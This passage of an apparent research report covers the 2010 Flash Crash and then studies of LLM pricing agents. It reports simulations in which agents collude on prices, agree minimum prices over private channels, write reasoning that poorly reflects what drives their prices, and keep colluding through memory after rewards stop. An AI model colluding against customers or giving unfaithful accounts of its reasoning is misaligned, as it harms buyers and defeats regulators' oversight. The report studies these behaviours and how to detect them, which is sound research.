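By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

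Many individual shares kept falling. Some small investors had left orders to sell if a price dropped below a certain level, and these orders now reached a market with hardly any buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

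### Sorting 15,000 accounts by their behaviour

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, traces who did what using audit records that the exchange supplies to the CFTC. For every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, the records show the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity and the time to the nearest second. They also show the sequence of trades within each second and which side of each trade was "aggressive", meaning that it traded immediately against an order already waiting.

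More than 15,000 accounts traded, and none had an official label such as "market maker". The researchers therefore classified them by volume and inventory, which is the number of contracts an account holds. An account counted as an intermediary if, over the three days before the crash, it met these conditions:

- It traded at least 10 contracts on at least one day.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5 percent of the contracts it had traded.
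- Its position during the day typically stayed within 0.5 percent of that volume from where it ended.

An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day could therefore end the day with a position of up to 500, but during the day its position could typically differ from that final figure by only about 50. The researchers called the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. Accounts whose net purchases or sales for the day were at least 15 percent of their volume were Fundamental Buyers or Sellers. Most of the remaining active accounts were Opportunistic Traders, a group that probably included many arbitrageurs.

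Intermediaries kept their label on 6 May whatever they did that day, so a high-frequency trader that panicked and sold everything would still be classified as a high-frequency trader. The labels for fundamental traders are less informative because the researchers assigned them separately each day. Someone who had planned to hold for a few minutes but sold heavily during the crash could be labelled a Fundamental Seller.

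The researchers then described how each group of intermediaries normally changed its inventory from one second to the next:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + Σ βᵢ × (Δpₜ₋ᵢ / 0.25) + εₜ

Here yₜ is the group's inventory in second t, and Δp is the change in price, divided by 0.25, the smallest possible change. The sum covers the current second and the previous 20. The coefficient δ shows how quickly the group returns to its usual inventory, and the βs show how its buying and selling move with prices. The researchers let every coefficient take a different value while prices were falling on 6 May, and another during the recovery.

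For the High Frequency Traders, only one of the 24 coefficients changed significantly during the fall, about what one would expect by chance. Several changed during the recovery, but a joint test found no significant change overall. The relationship did change for the Market Makers.

In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The strongest evidence that they did not cause it is how small their positions were relative to the selling. While prices fell, Fundamental Sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. The High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. These intermediaries' positions were therefore far too small to have absorbed the imbalance, and Opportunistic Traders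 took most of it.

The evidence that High Frequency Traders contributed to the crash comes from trades just before the price moved. On the three ordinary days, they made 34 percent of aggressive sales at the best available bid, but 55 percent of the last 100 before the bid dropped. So they tended to take the last contracts available at a price and push it to the next level. The 2014 version argues that this only speeds up small price changes on calm days, but can deepen a fall when sellers already outnumber buyers. It also notes that High Frequency Traders were selling off their inventories just as buyers became scarce.

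The published version emphasizes the finding that these traders' behaviour did not change, and explicitly avoids causal claims from the regression. Unchanged behaviour is weak evidence that they did not worsen the crash, because the same response can do far more damage when few buyers are left. The records cannot show how far prices would have fallen if these traders had kept their 2,000 contracts.

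Other researchers cannot easily check the analysis. According to the 2014 version, the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after the first results came out, which also prevented Kirilenko and colleagues from estimating how much high-frequency trading costs market makers.

### When linked prices stop moving together

The audit records cover a single exchange, so they cannot show whether the futures market had become disconnected from the stock market. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen looked for this disconnection by comparing prices that should move together.

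The E-mini and SPY follow the same index. If E-minis are slightly cheaper, an arbitrageur can buy them and sell SPY, which connects a seller of futures with buyers in the stock market. Arbitrageurs do the same for a share that trades on a dozen exchanges. If they stop, a large seller can reach only the buyers on one exchange, and the price there has to fall further to attract enough of them.

Menkveld and Yueshen could not observe arbitrageurs directly, so they measured how far prices differed between trading venues from moment to moment. They used statistical process control, a standard method for detecting when a process departs from its normal range (Menkveld, 2017, *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*). A simple version would track the gap between the highest and lowest price for a share across exchanges. If that gap is normally 1 cent with a standard deviation of 1 cent, an alarm might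 sound whenever it exceeds 4 cents. The time of the first alarm estimates when arbitrage broke down.

The differences became unusually large seconds before prices collapsed, both for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 stocks in the index that fell most. The price of 3M stock on one exchange, BATS, drifted away from its price on the others just before the plunge. *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen's article in INSEAD Knowledge, adds that the stocks whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

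This order of events fits a breakdown in arbitrage, but other explanations fit too. Traders may have withdrawn from some exchanges because they already feared a crash, in which case the gaps and the crash had the same cause. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. The 31 stocks are also a selected group, so we can't tell from them how often similar gaps appear without a crash. Checking 31 stocks every second of a trading day, with one false alarm per thousand checks, would produce about 725 false alarms a day.

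The theory is also hard to reconcile with the official report, in which arbitrageurs spread the crash through their normal trading. Both accounts could be right if arbitrage first spread the selling to the stock market and then failed. When the price gap was widest, sellers were offering E-minis for over 1 percent less than buyers were bidding for SPY. This apparently happened during the recovery, when E-mini prices rose more slowly than SPY prices and Waddell & Reed's program was still selling.

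Menkveld and Yueshen used the company's own trading records to estimate that the sale cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4 to 5.6 percent of the sale's value. A 1 percent gap on the whole sale would account for only $41 million, so the estimate must include other losses, presumably from the general fall in price. The data company Nanex had argued that the program never submitted orders that would execute immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found in the same records that half were market orders, which execute immediately.

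Garrison, Jain and Paddrik (2019), in *Cross-Asset Market Order Flow, Liquidity, and Price Discovery*, supply some of the missing comparison with other days. They analysed 553.73 million messages about the E-mini and SPY, including new orders, trades and cancellations, from the ten most volatile days between 2014 and 2017 and ten matching days a year earlier. For each market they calculated

order imbalance = new buy orders / all new orders

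This figure tended to rise and fall together for SPY and the E-mini, so traders as a group were buying both or selling both. If they had mainly been arbitraging, it would have risen for one as it fell for the other, because an arbitrageur buys one and sells the other. The link was especially strong for trades on volatile days, but it was brief, and the researchers found no build-up over time. Selling in both markets at once is therefore fairly common and does not usually turn into a crash.

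Cancellations made up a smaller share of SPY messages on the volatile days, 40.6 percent instead of 45.7 percent, while the share of trades doubled. This gives little sign that traders on those days responded mainly by withdrawing their orders. However, the total number of messages may have risen, so the number of cancellations could have increased even though their share fell.

### Why the cause is still disputed

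In 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead others. He had allegedly placed large orders to sell E-minis at prices too far above the market to execute. An account of completed trades, such as the one by Kirilenko and colleagues, would omit these orders.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, therefore obtained the order messages. Their data included all changes to the ten best price levels on each side of the E-mini market, timed to the millisecond, and messages for SPY from the Nasdaq exchange. They found that sell orders far from the market price had indeed piled up in the hour before the crash. But on a sample of days, they found that such imbalances had only a tiny effect on later prices, or none. They consider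 Sarao an unlikely cause and find the data consistent with the official explanation that a large, badly executed sale hit an unsettled market.

That is reasonable evidence against the spoofing theory, but it does not rule it out. A program that normally ignored distant orders might have reacted to them on an unusually tense day. Aldrich and colleagues accept that they cannot disprove this, because they don't know which signals the trading programs responded to.

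They also found a possible cause that nobody had reported before. Around the start of the crash, reports of SPY trades began to reach the public data feed later and later. In a market falling 5 percent in three and a half minutes, a 90-second-old price could be about 2 percent too high. Anyone comparing the feeds might have seen a large gap between futures and SPY even if the true prices were close, and might sensibly have stopped trading. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were marked as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards.

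However, the five-second pause in the E-mini came shortly before the correct labelling. Since the two happened almost together and only once, we cannot tell from the records which started the recovery, or whether the pause made the correct labelling possible. The delays may equally have been a result of so much trading at once. Aldrich and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

Waddell & Reed sold 75,000 E-mini contracts, less than 2 percent of that day's trading by the volume figures of Kirilenko and colleagues. That percentage is a poor measure of the sale's effect, because traders who buy and resell within seconds add to volume without taking contracts off the market. The 35,000 contracts the company sold before the pause roughly equaled the whole imbalance between Fundamental Sellers and Buyers.

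CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, published a timeline in which futures fell first and shares such as 3M followed. But in testimony a few days after the crash, CME Group (2010) said its preliminary review had found no futures trading that contributed to the fall in shares. The timeline alone cannot show whether futures trading contributed, because E-mini prices normally move before share prices.

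Other researchers have studied why the market was so fragile. *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara, 2010) emphasises order toxicity, the risk to market makers of trading with people who know more than they do. Its measure of toxicity was abnormally high for hours before the crash, which suggests that market makers already had reason to withdraw. *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (Madhavan, 2012) finds that how widely trading was spread across venues helped explain which prices moved most. Both findings are compatible with a large sale having triggered the crash. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, concludes that there was "no one culprit".

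Even complete records cannot resolve this, because they show only what happened that afternoon. Tran and Yu could copy a simulated market and change a single price, but nobody can rerun 6 May without the sale of 75,000 contracts, or with that sale spread over a whole day, because the programs that were trading are not available. Aldrich and colleagues simulate similar crashes, but their simulation shows only that a large sale could have been enough to cause one.

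### Mini flash crashes

Smaller crashes are common enough to study statistically. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted cases in which a price moved steadily in one direction by more than 0.8 percent, over more than ten trades and within 1.5 seconds. Among 100 heavily traded American stocks, they found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines stock alone accounted for 444 events on one day in January 2021, when traders who had bet against certain stocks were rushing to buy them back. Excluding those 444, the number of events roughly doubled between the two years.

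The largest price jumps tended to come after very little trading, and the gap between the best bid and the best offer had usually widened beforehand. Henrichs and colleagues therefore think traders cancel orders and leave gaps among the remaining prices, so an ordinary market order can push the price a long way. But their data contain only trades and the best quotes, so they could not observe the cancellations or the gaps directly. Such jumps could happen whether people or programs cancelled the orders.

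They measured recovery as

η = (price at the end of the event − later price) / (price at the end − price at the start)

If a share falls from $50.00 to $49.50 and later trades at $49.90, η is 0.8, meaning the price has recovered 80 percent of its fall. Some prices recovered after a single trade, while others stayed near their new level. Whether a price would recover was mostly clear within 50 to 100 trades, probably too soon for a person to intervene.

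### Simulated traders that plan a bubble

None of this requires programs to coordinate, but recent simulations suggest that some could learn to destabilise a market together. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) simulates learning programs with a planning module, which lets them anticipate how today's trades will affect later prices. The programs trade alongside feedback traders, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

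Suppose good news raises the value of an asset from 100 to 102. If the programs buy enough to push the price to 103, feedback traders may follow and take it to 106. The programs can then sell to them before the price returns to 102. This strategy has two problems. Once the price reaches 106, each program has an incentive to sell before the others do. And if one doesn't help inflate the price, no large bubble forms, so the others have no good way to punish it. When feedback trading was strong in the simulations, the programs settled on this strategy without exchanging messages. They solved both problems with rules that respond when prices cross certain thresholds.

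Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because programs do not detect whether they are in a laboratory. Even if the programs behave the same in both places, the results may not carry over, because the simulated feedback traders may be much easier to exploit than real investors.

Order records with account identities could help detect such a scheme. An investigator would look for a small group of accounts that repeatedly bought before the feedback traders and sold to them near the peak. But several well-informed traders who independently expected others to follow the trend could produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, the investigator would need copies of the accounts' trading programs to test how the others respond when one sells early.

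### The records behind each reconstruction

None of the studies had every kind of record:

| Study | Accounts identified | Orders recorded | Markets covered | Finest timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirilenko and colleagues | All | Completed trades only | E-mini | One second, with trades in sequence |
| Menkveld and Yueshen | The large seller | Snapshots of waiting orders | E-mini, SPY and shares on several exchanges | 25 milliseconds |
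| Aldrich and colleagues | None | New, changed and cancelled orders | E-mini and SPY | One millisecond or less |
| Garrison and colleagues | None | New orders, trades and cancellations | E-mini and SPY on 13 exchanges | 10 milliseconds |
| Henrichs and colleagues | None | Trades and best quotes | American shares | One millisecond or less |

Account identities let researchers compare the same traders before and during the crash. Without them, 1,000 sales by one program look the same as one sale each by 1,000 investors. Testing a claim about spoofing requires records of cancelled orders, and testing whether arbitrage failed requires data from several venues.

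Comparing venues also requires synchronised clocks. E-minis trade near Chicago and Nasdaq's computers are in New Jersey, and a signal takes roughly 10 milliseconds to make the round trip. If the Chicago exchange's clock were 10 milliseconds fast, a reaction in New Jersey could appear to come before its cause in Chicago. Aldrich and colleagues could compare the two markets because both exchanges set their clocks by GPS.

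Even a complete set of these records would not identify the software behind each account. Market data do not show which traders use which algorithms, and Goldstein gives this as a reason for relying on simulations. If several apparently unrelated accounts sold at the same moment because they used the same AI model, the records would show the sales but not the model.

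## How LLM agents price and what their written reasoning reveals

An investigator who knows which language model sets a firm's prices can run that model in a simulated market and read what it writes. Nearly all the evidence so far on how LLM agents price comes from such simulations, although companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing in real markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms with generative AI pricing tools.

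### Sellers that arrive trained

LLM agents don't need the long training that Q-learning programs do, because the underlying models have already learned from a vast amount of text and can apply common business advice from the first sale. Fish and colleagues ran their LLM agents for only 300 periods, which is less than a year for a shop that changes its price once a day.

This research began with their first experiment, in the winter of 2023–24. Two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 competed in the logit duopoly, in 21 sessions with each of two prompts. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned cooperation or retaliation. The first also included the instruction "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", while the second instead included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

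Prices ended up above the Nash level with both prompts. With the second, they averaged 1.689 over the last 50 periods, which gives an index on prices of 0.48. The first prompt led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly maximum. The second prompt's remark about sales gave the agents no new information, since agents with the first prompt consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether a lower price usually sells more. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on.

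When one agent of each kind competed, the one with the second prompt charged less and earned more, although both charged more than the Nash price. A shop owner whose rival uses the first prompt would therefore earn more with the second.

In 2025, Fish and colleagues tried a third prompt that told the agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. If the threat of a price war was keeping prices high, caring less about the future should have lowered them, but the average price was 1.685, almost the same as before. The instruction was probably too mild to be a good test. Even a firm with a discount factor of 0.95 prefers earlier profit. At prices only slightly higher than these, the threat of a permanent price war would deter any firm with a discount factor above about 0.24 from undercutting.

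GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and their main findings held. Tran and Yu also used GPT-5.2 but did not find profits significantly above the Nash level. Their result may differ because of how they set up the agents, or by chance, since they ran only eight sessions.

### Evidence of a fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the plans that the agents write for their own later use. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from agents given the first prompt, and those agents also charged higher prices.

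To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers returned to an early period of each session, deleted the agent's notes, and replaced its plan with a single sentence, such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". They then compared the agent's next price with the original one. Across 3,024 such trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9 percent of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. Plans to undercut the rival lowered prices by 0.038. The notes were deleted in both cases, so the deletion cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

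This is good evidence that written plans affect prices, but weaker evidence that fear of a price war does. The implanted sentence also includes advice not to cut the price much, which the agent might follow whatever the reason given. Testing a plan with the same advice but no mention of a price war would help separate the effect of the advice from that of the fear. The trials also covered only periods 2 to 13, so they provide little evidence about why prices stayed high later.

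On the whole, the agents seem to have feared price wars that their rivals would not have started. In the price data, agents with the first prompt lowered their price by 0.10 in the next period for each unit their rival had cut, and agents with the second by 0.02. The agents also tended to stay close to their own last price, so the response to a lasting cut would build up over several periods, to about 0.20 and 0.03. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with reward and punishment, but these responses are less than those of an ordinary competitor in this market, which lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of a cut. The averages may hide a few harsh responses.

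### Four sellers and eleven mixes of models

Competing shops may well use different models. Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* studies this case in a simulated market with four sellers, a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The agents used the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, set to the least reasoning each developer allows. Their prompt was a shortened version of the first prompt above.

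Lee ran each mix 20 times, for 200 periods each. The table covers the last 50 periods of each run, and a run counts as stable if prices changed in at most five of them.

| Models in the market | Index on profits | Average price | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
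| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Claude and Gemini kept profits high. The GPT-only markets had the highest prices but the lowest profits, because in 14 of the 20 runs prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing.

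The opening price had a large effect on where prices settled. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, before seeing any rival's price. Prices then usually fell for about 30 periods and stopped, tending to stop higher in markets with Gemini. But four of the Gemini-only runs settled at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned 0.034 per period, less than half the Nash profit. By the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 2.05 would have earned 0.459 in that period, and 0.201 in later ones even if all its rivals had matched the cut. No plausible punishment could make such a cut unprofitable for a patient seller, so bad optimisation explains these prices better than collusion does.

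Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek had an index of 0.73, compared with an average of 0.48 for the two models' single-model markets. For Claude and DeepSeek, the index was 0.33 together and averaged 0.52 separately. The clearest drop was in markets with all four models, but it was significant on only one of two tests after correcting for the number of comparisons. The mix of models had a much larger effect on whether prices settled, which they did in 102 of 120 runs without GPT and only 11 of 100 with it.

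The sellers that kept prices high did not profit the most from them. When two models shared a market, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. For example, when Gemini and DeepSeek were paired, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, but Gemini's profit index was 0.59 and DeepSeek's was 0.87. After period 30, Gemini cut its price only 22 percent of the time when a rival newly undercut it, and Claude did so only 18 percent of the time. This fits Tran and Yu's finding that few prompted models punish price cuts.

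The number of sellers also affects prices, though perhaps less than the choice of model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that simulated prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two patient LLM agents, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Prices in Lee's markets with four Claude sellers averaged 44 percent above the Nash price. LLM agents that competed with Q-learning programs priced close to the competitive level for 1,000 periods, so high prices among LLM agents may not last when a rival uses a very different method.

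### Agents that can talk to each other

Coordination is easier if agents can exchange messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". An investigator with the messages would not need to infer the agreement from prices.

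When Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. The company calls this collusion too, but does not report how high the prices were, what the agents earned or how many times it ran the experiment. Sellers with the same costs might also match prices if they were competing hard.

The agents may also have chosen the same prices because they were alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a computer game gave a branch of their code the same name. Similarity doesn't always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

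### Whether the text matches the prices

An agent's messages and plans would be much more useful to an investigator if they reliably revealed why it charges a high price. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested how well agents' reasoning matches their behaviour. They ran nine models in a simulated market with two sellers, and eight of those models in a market with three. They asked the agents to reason step by step before setting each price.

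Their first measure, structural faithfulness, is about whether the text names the influences that appear in the data. If an agent often writes that its rival's price affects its own, the rival's past prices should help to predict what the agent charges. A separate language model extracted such claims from the text. The researchers then used statistical tests to look for links between the agent's price, sales and profit and its rival's price. For two sellers, the score is

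C = (3J + 2φ + 1) / 6

J is the number of links found in both the text and the data, divided by the number found in either. φ is the proportion of those shared links that run in the same direction in both. GPT-5 had a J of 0.917 and a φ of 0.935, which give a score of 0.937 out of 1.

The other measure, intent divergence, compares the agent's stated attitude with its prices. The researchers used keywords to label the text in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They labelled the price competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if above, and neutral if about the same. The divergence is 0 if each label is as common in the text as in the prices, and 1 if the text and prices have no labels in common.

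The table shows six of the nine models. The last two columns are for markets with two sellers.

| Model | Index on profits, two sellers | Index on profits, three sellers | Structural faithfulness | Intent divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
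| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Sonnet 4.5 came closest to monopoly profits. Its text described its attitude fairly well but described what influenced its prices poorly. GPT-5 described those influences best and also earned more than the Nash profit. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between profits and structural faithfulness was −0.30, which is not significant. Lee and Park conclude that reading the text is not enough of a safeguard on its own. They recommend also auditing prices and testing how agents respond to hypothetical moves by rivals.

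That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. With only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.8 to 0.45. More importantly, neither measure tests whether a reader could recognise collusion. Prices determine sales and profit in this market, so an agent can score well by mentioning links that would exist in any seller's data. Two agents that both hold the monopoly price count as neutral, because neither is undercutting the other. Intent divergence compares only totals, so an agent could score a perfect 0 by writing cooperatively whenever it undercut its rival and competitively whenever it charged more.

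The word counts in Lee's four-seller experiment are better evidence that text can mislead. Across all mixes of models, DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53 percent of its plans and notes and Claude in only 4 percent, although Claude charged much more when all four sellers ran the same model. A search for words such as "collude" would have flagged DeepSeek most often and almost never GPT, which charged the highest prices in those same-model markets. The Gemini agents stuck at 3.00 described their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no seller had a reason to leave, although each could have multiplied its profit by cutting its price.

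### Text as an additional signal

Written reasoning is an imperfect signal of collusion, but in Lee and Park's experiment it helped to separate most of the collusive models from the others. Lee and Park found no cooperative language in the reasoning of the six open models, five of which earned less than the Nash profit with two sellers. They also accept that a regulator could have identified the Claude models' coordination from their reasoning alone.

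A model's plans also deserve more weight than explanations it never sees again. A plan goes back into the model's prompt in the next period, so it can change later prices, as the implanted sentences did. An explanation that the model never sees again can't change later prices, and it may leave out what influenced the model's decision. Lee and Park cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20 percent of the time. Answers to general questions are even less useful. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, and it answered that it would not, although GPT-4 agents had earned close to monopoly profits in their simulation.

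Garra suggests that regulators may need to look at an agent's instructions and reasoning as well as its prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* treats reasoning as only suggestive, since authorities judge human firms by their conduct and cannot verify what executives were thinking. The two views are compatible if the text only helps an investigator decide what to test next. In the earlier example, a screen flagged 65 markets, 16 of them with collusion. If a search of the agents' plans picked out 70 percent of the colluding markets and 20 percent of the others, and its errors were unrelated to the screen's, about 11 colluding markets and 10 competing ones would remain. The chance of collusion in each would rise from one in four to about one in two, and an investigator could run forced-deviation tests on 21 markets instead of 65.

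### Collusion that outlasts its reward

If an agent's own records influence its behaviour, changing its incentives may not be enough to change what it does. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Sticky Collusion* with agents that check each other's work, a task that involves no prices or market.

Two agents each check a piece of code and then judge whether the other did its check correctly. They may accept the other's work only on the basis of its complete log, but the log has at least 2,000 characters and a message can hold only 200. They can therefore obey this rule only by rejecting. However, they earn ten points for each correct verdict, and accepting is usually correct. Cahyono counts it as collusion when both accept.

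For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs that had started to collude and continued each history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Penalty for breaking the rule, with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
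| Rewards stop, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Rewards stop, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Rewards stop, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion, but it was not needed to sustain it. Memory kept it going, although the part of memory that mattered differed between models. Deleting the private reflections made little difference, so an auditor who read only those might have missed what sustained the collusion.

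Replacing one agent after the rewards had stopped ended joint acceptance, because the new agent always rejected. But the remaining agent still accepted in 56 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. If the rewards continued, collusion often resumed. With GPT-6-Luna, pairs with one experienced agent began to collude within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs for pairs of new agents.

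Pricing agents may be less persistent, because a seller that keeps its price high passes up the profit from undercutting, whereas an agent checking code loses nothing by continuing to accept work after the rewards stop. The result also varied by task. Telling GPT-6-Luna agents that the rewards had stopped nearly ended the collusion in a small test where they searched databases instead of checking code. "Collusion" is also a strong word for agents that cannot both follow the rule and do their job. When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faulty work, the agents read the full logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

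Cahyono also tried the experiment in the simulated duopoly of Fish and colleagues, with GPT-6-Luna agents in five markets. In three of them, both sellers settled on prices between the midpoint of the Nash and monopoly prices and 20 percent above the monopoly price, and stayed in that range for the next ten periods. When a new agent replaced one of the sellers, both prices were in the range in only 9 of 30 periods across the three markets. The replacement did not restore competition, because new agents opened near the price ceiling in their prompt, which was above the monopoly price. An order to wipe a pricing agent's memory could therefore end the coordination and still leave customers paying more.

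## Monitoring markets and systems with many AI agents

The LLM agents in the previous section mostly competed in small markets that researchers had built, so the researchers knew every agent, cost and price. In an agent ecosystem, many agents with different owners act in the same market or system, and no owner has all the records.

There is hardly any evidence yet from live systems. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, reviewed research on LLM agents that trade and found no study that records coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. Almost all the records of coordination came from simulated markets or from teams of agents within one firm. Ren and colleagues could read some studies only in summary, so they may have missed something. Still, the gap is unsurprising because firms cannot see their competitors' logs.

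### What each method would need

The methods in this report depend on different combinations of five things:

- a competitive benchmark, meaning what the agents would do if each cared only about its own current profit
- the date when each firm deployed or changed its agent
- the identity of each agent's operator, and the model it runs on
- complete logs of what each agent saw, wrote and did
- the right to rerun the agents in a copy of their market

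The table shows which methods an investigator could use on LLM pricing agents now, which would work with access to private records or systems, and which do not apply to these agents.

| Method | Main needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Price and bid screens | Published prices or bids | Works now, to choose what to investigate |
| Simulations | The model and a plausible market | Works now, to show what could happen |
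| Before-and-after studies | Deployment dates | Works with access |
| Conduct tests | A benchmark and agent identities | Works with access |
| Forced price cuts | A benchmark and the right to rerun | Works with access |
| Retraining one agent against frozen rivals | The right to rerun | Works with access |
| Reading plans and messages | Complete logs | Works with access |
| Order-by-order reconstruction | Complete logs and agent identities | Works with access |
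| Regret audits | Choice probabilities and vast records | Does not carry over |
| Strategy graphs | Few situations, with one fixed answer in each | Does not carry over |
| Bans on certain pricing rules | A rule that an auditor can recognise | Does not carry over |
| Programs trained on known cartels | Proven cases of collusion by agents | Does not carry over |
| Comparison with simulated Q-learning prices | Agents that use Q-learning | Does not carry over |

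### Methods that work now

Price screens need only published data, so an authority can run them without knowing whether a person or an agent set the prices. But they will produce many false alarms. In Lee's simulations, prices usually settled in markets with four Claude sellers, where profits stayed high, and also in markets with four DeepSeek sellers, where profits were much closer to the Nash level. A screen for steady prices would have flagged many of both.

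Anyone can also run a commercially available model in a simulated market. This is an inexpensive way to test whether the model tends to keep prices high, but small changes in the prompt can change prices a lot. A simulation that doesn't use a firm's own prompt is therefore weak evidence about that firm.

### Methods that need access

The German fuel study inferred when stations had adopted software from abrupt changes in their pricing. This would be harder with LLM agents because a firm can change an agent's behaviour at any time by editing its prompt. The developer can also update the model without notice, as Ren and colleagues point out. The price data might then contain several breaks, none of which marks the day the firm began using an agent. However, if the date of a model update is known, an investigator could compare prices before and after it in markets where every seller used the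 model and in markets where none did.

Conduct tests require knowing which firms share a supplier. Calder-Wang and Kim could work this out for rental software from press releases and conference surveys. A shop has little reason to announce which model sets its prices, and it may switch models often, so an investigator would probably have to demand this information.

Forced price cuts remain the most direct test of punishment, but they require copies of all the agents that might respond. Randomness also becomes a bigger problem as the number of agents grows. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which leading models, given identical inputs, repeated their decision 50 to 96 percent of the time. If ten agents each independently repeated 96 percent of their decisions, all ten would repeat in only about two-thirds of rounds.

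An investigator can deal with this by averaging over many copies. If chance made an agent's price vary between copies with a standard deviation of 0.10, the investigator would need about 63 copies with the forced cut and 63 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a response of 0.05. Following ten agents for five rounds in each copy would require 6,300 model calls, which is affordable.

Retraining one agent against frozen copies of its rivals takes more calls. Tran and Yu's training runs used roughly 40,000 responses each, so retraining is feasible for a small market. However, it shows only whether a competitor could exploit the agents.

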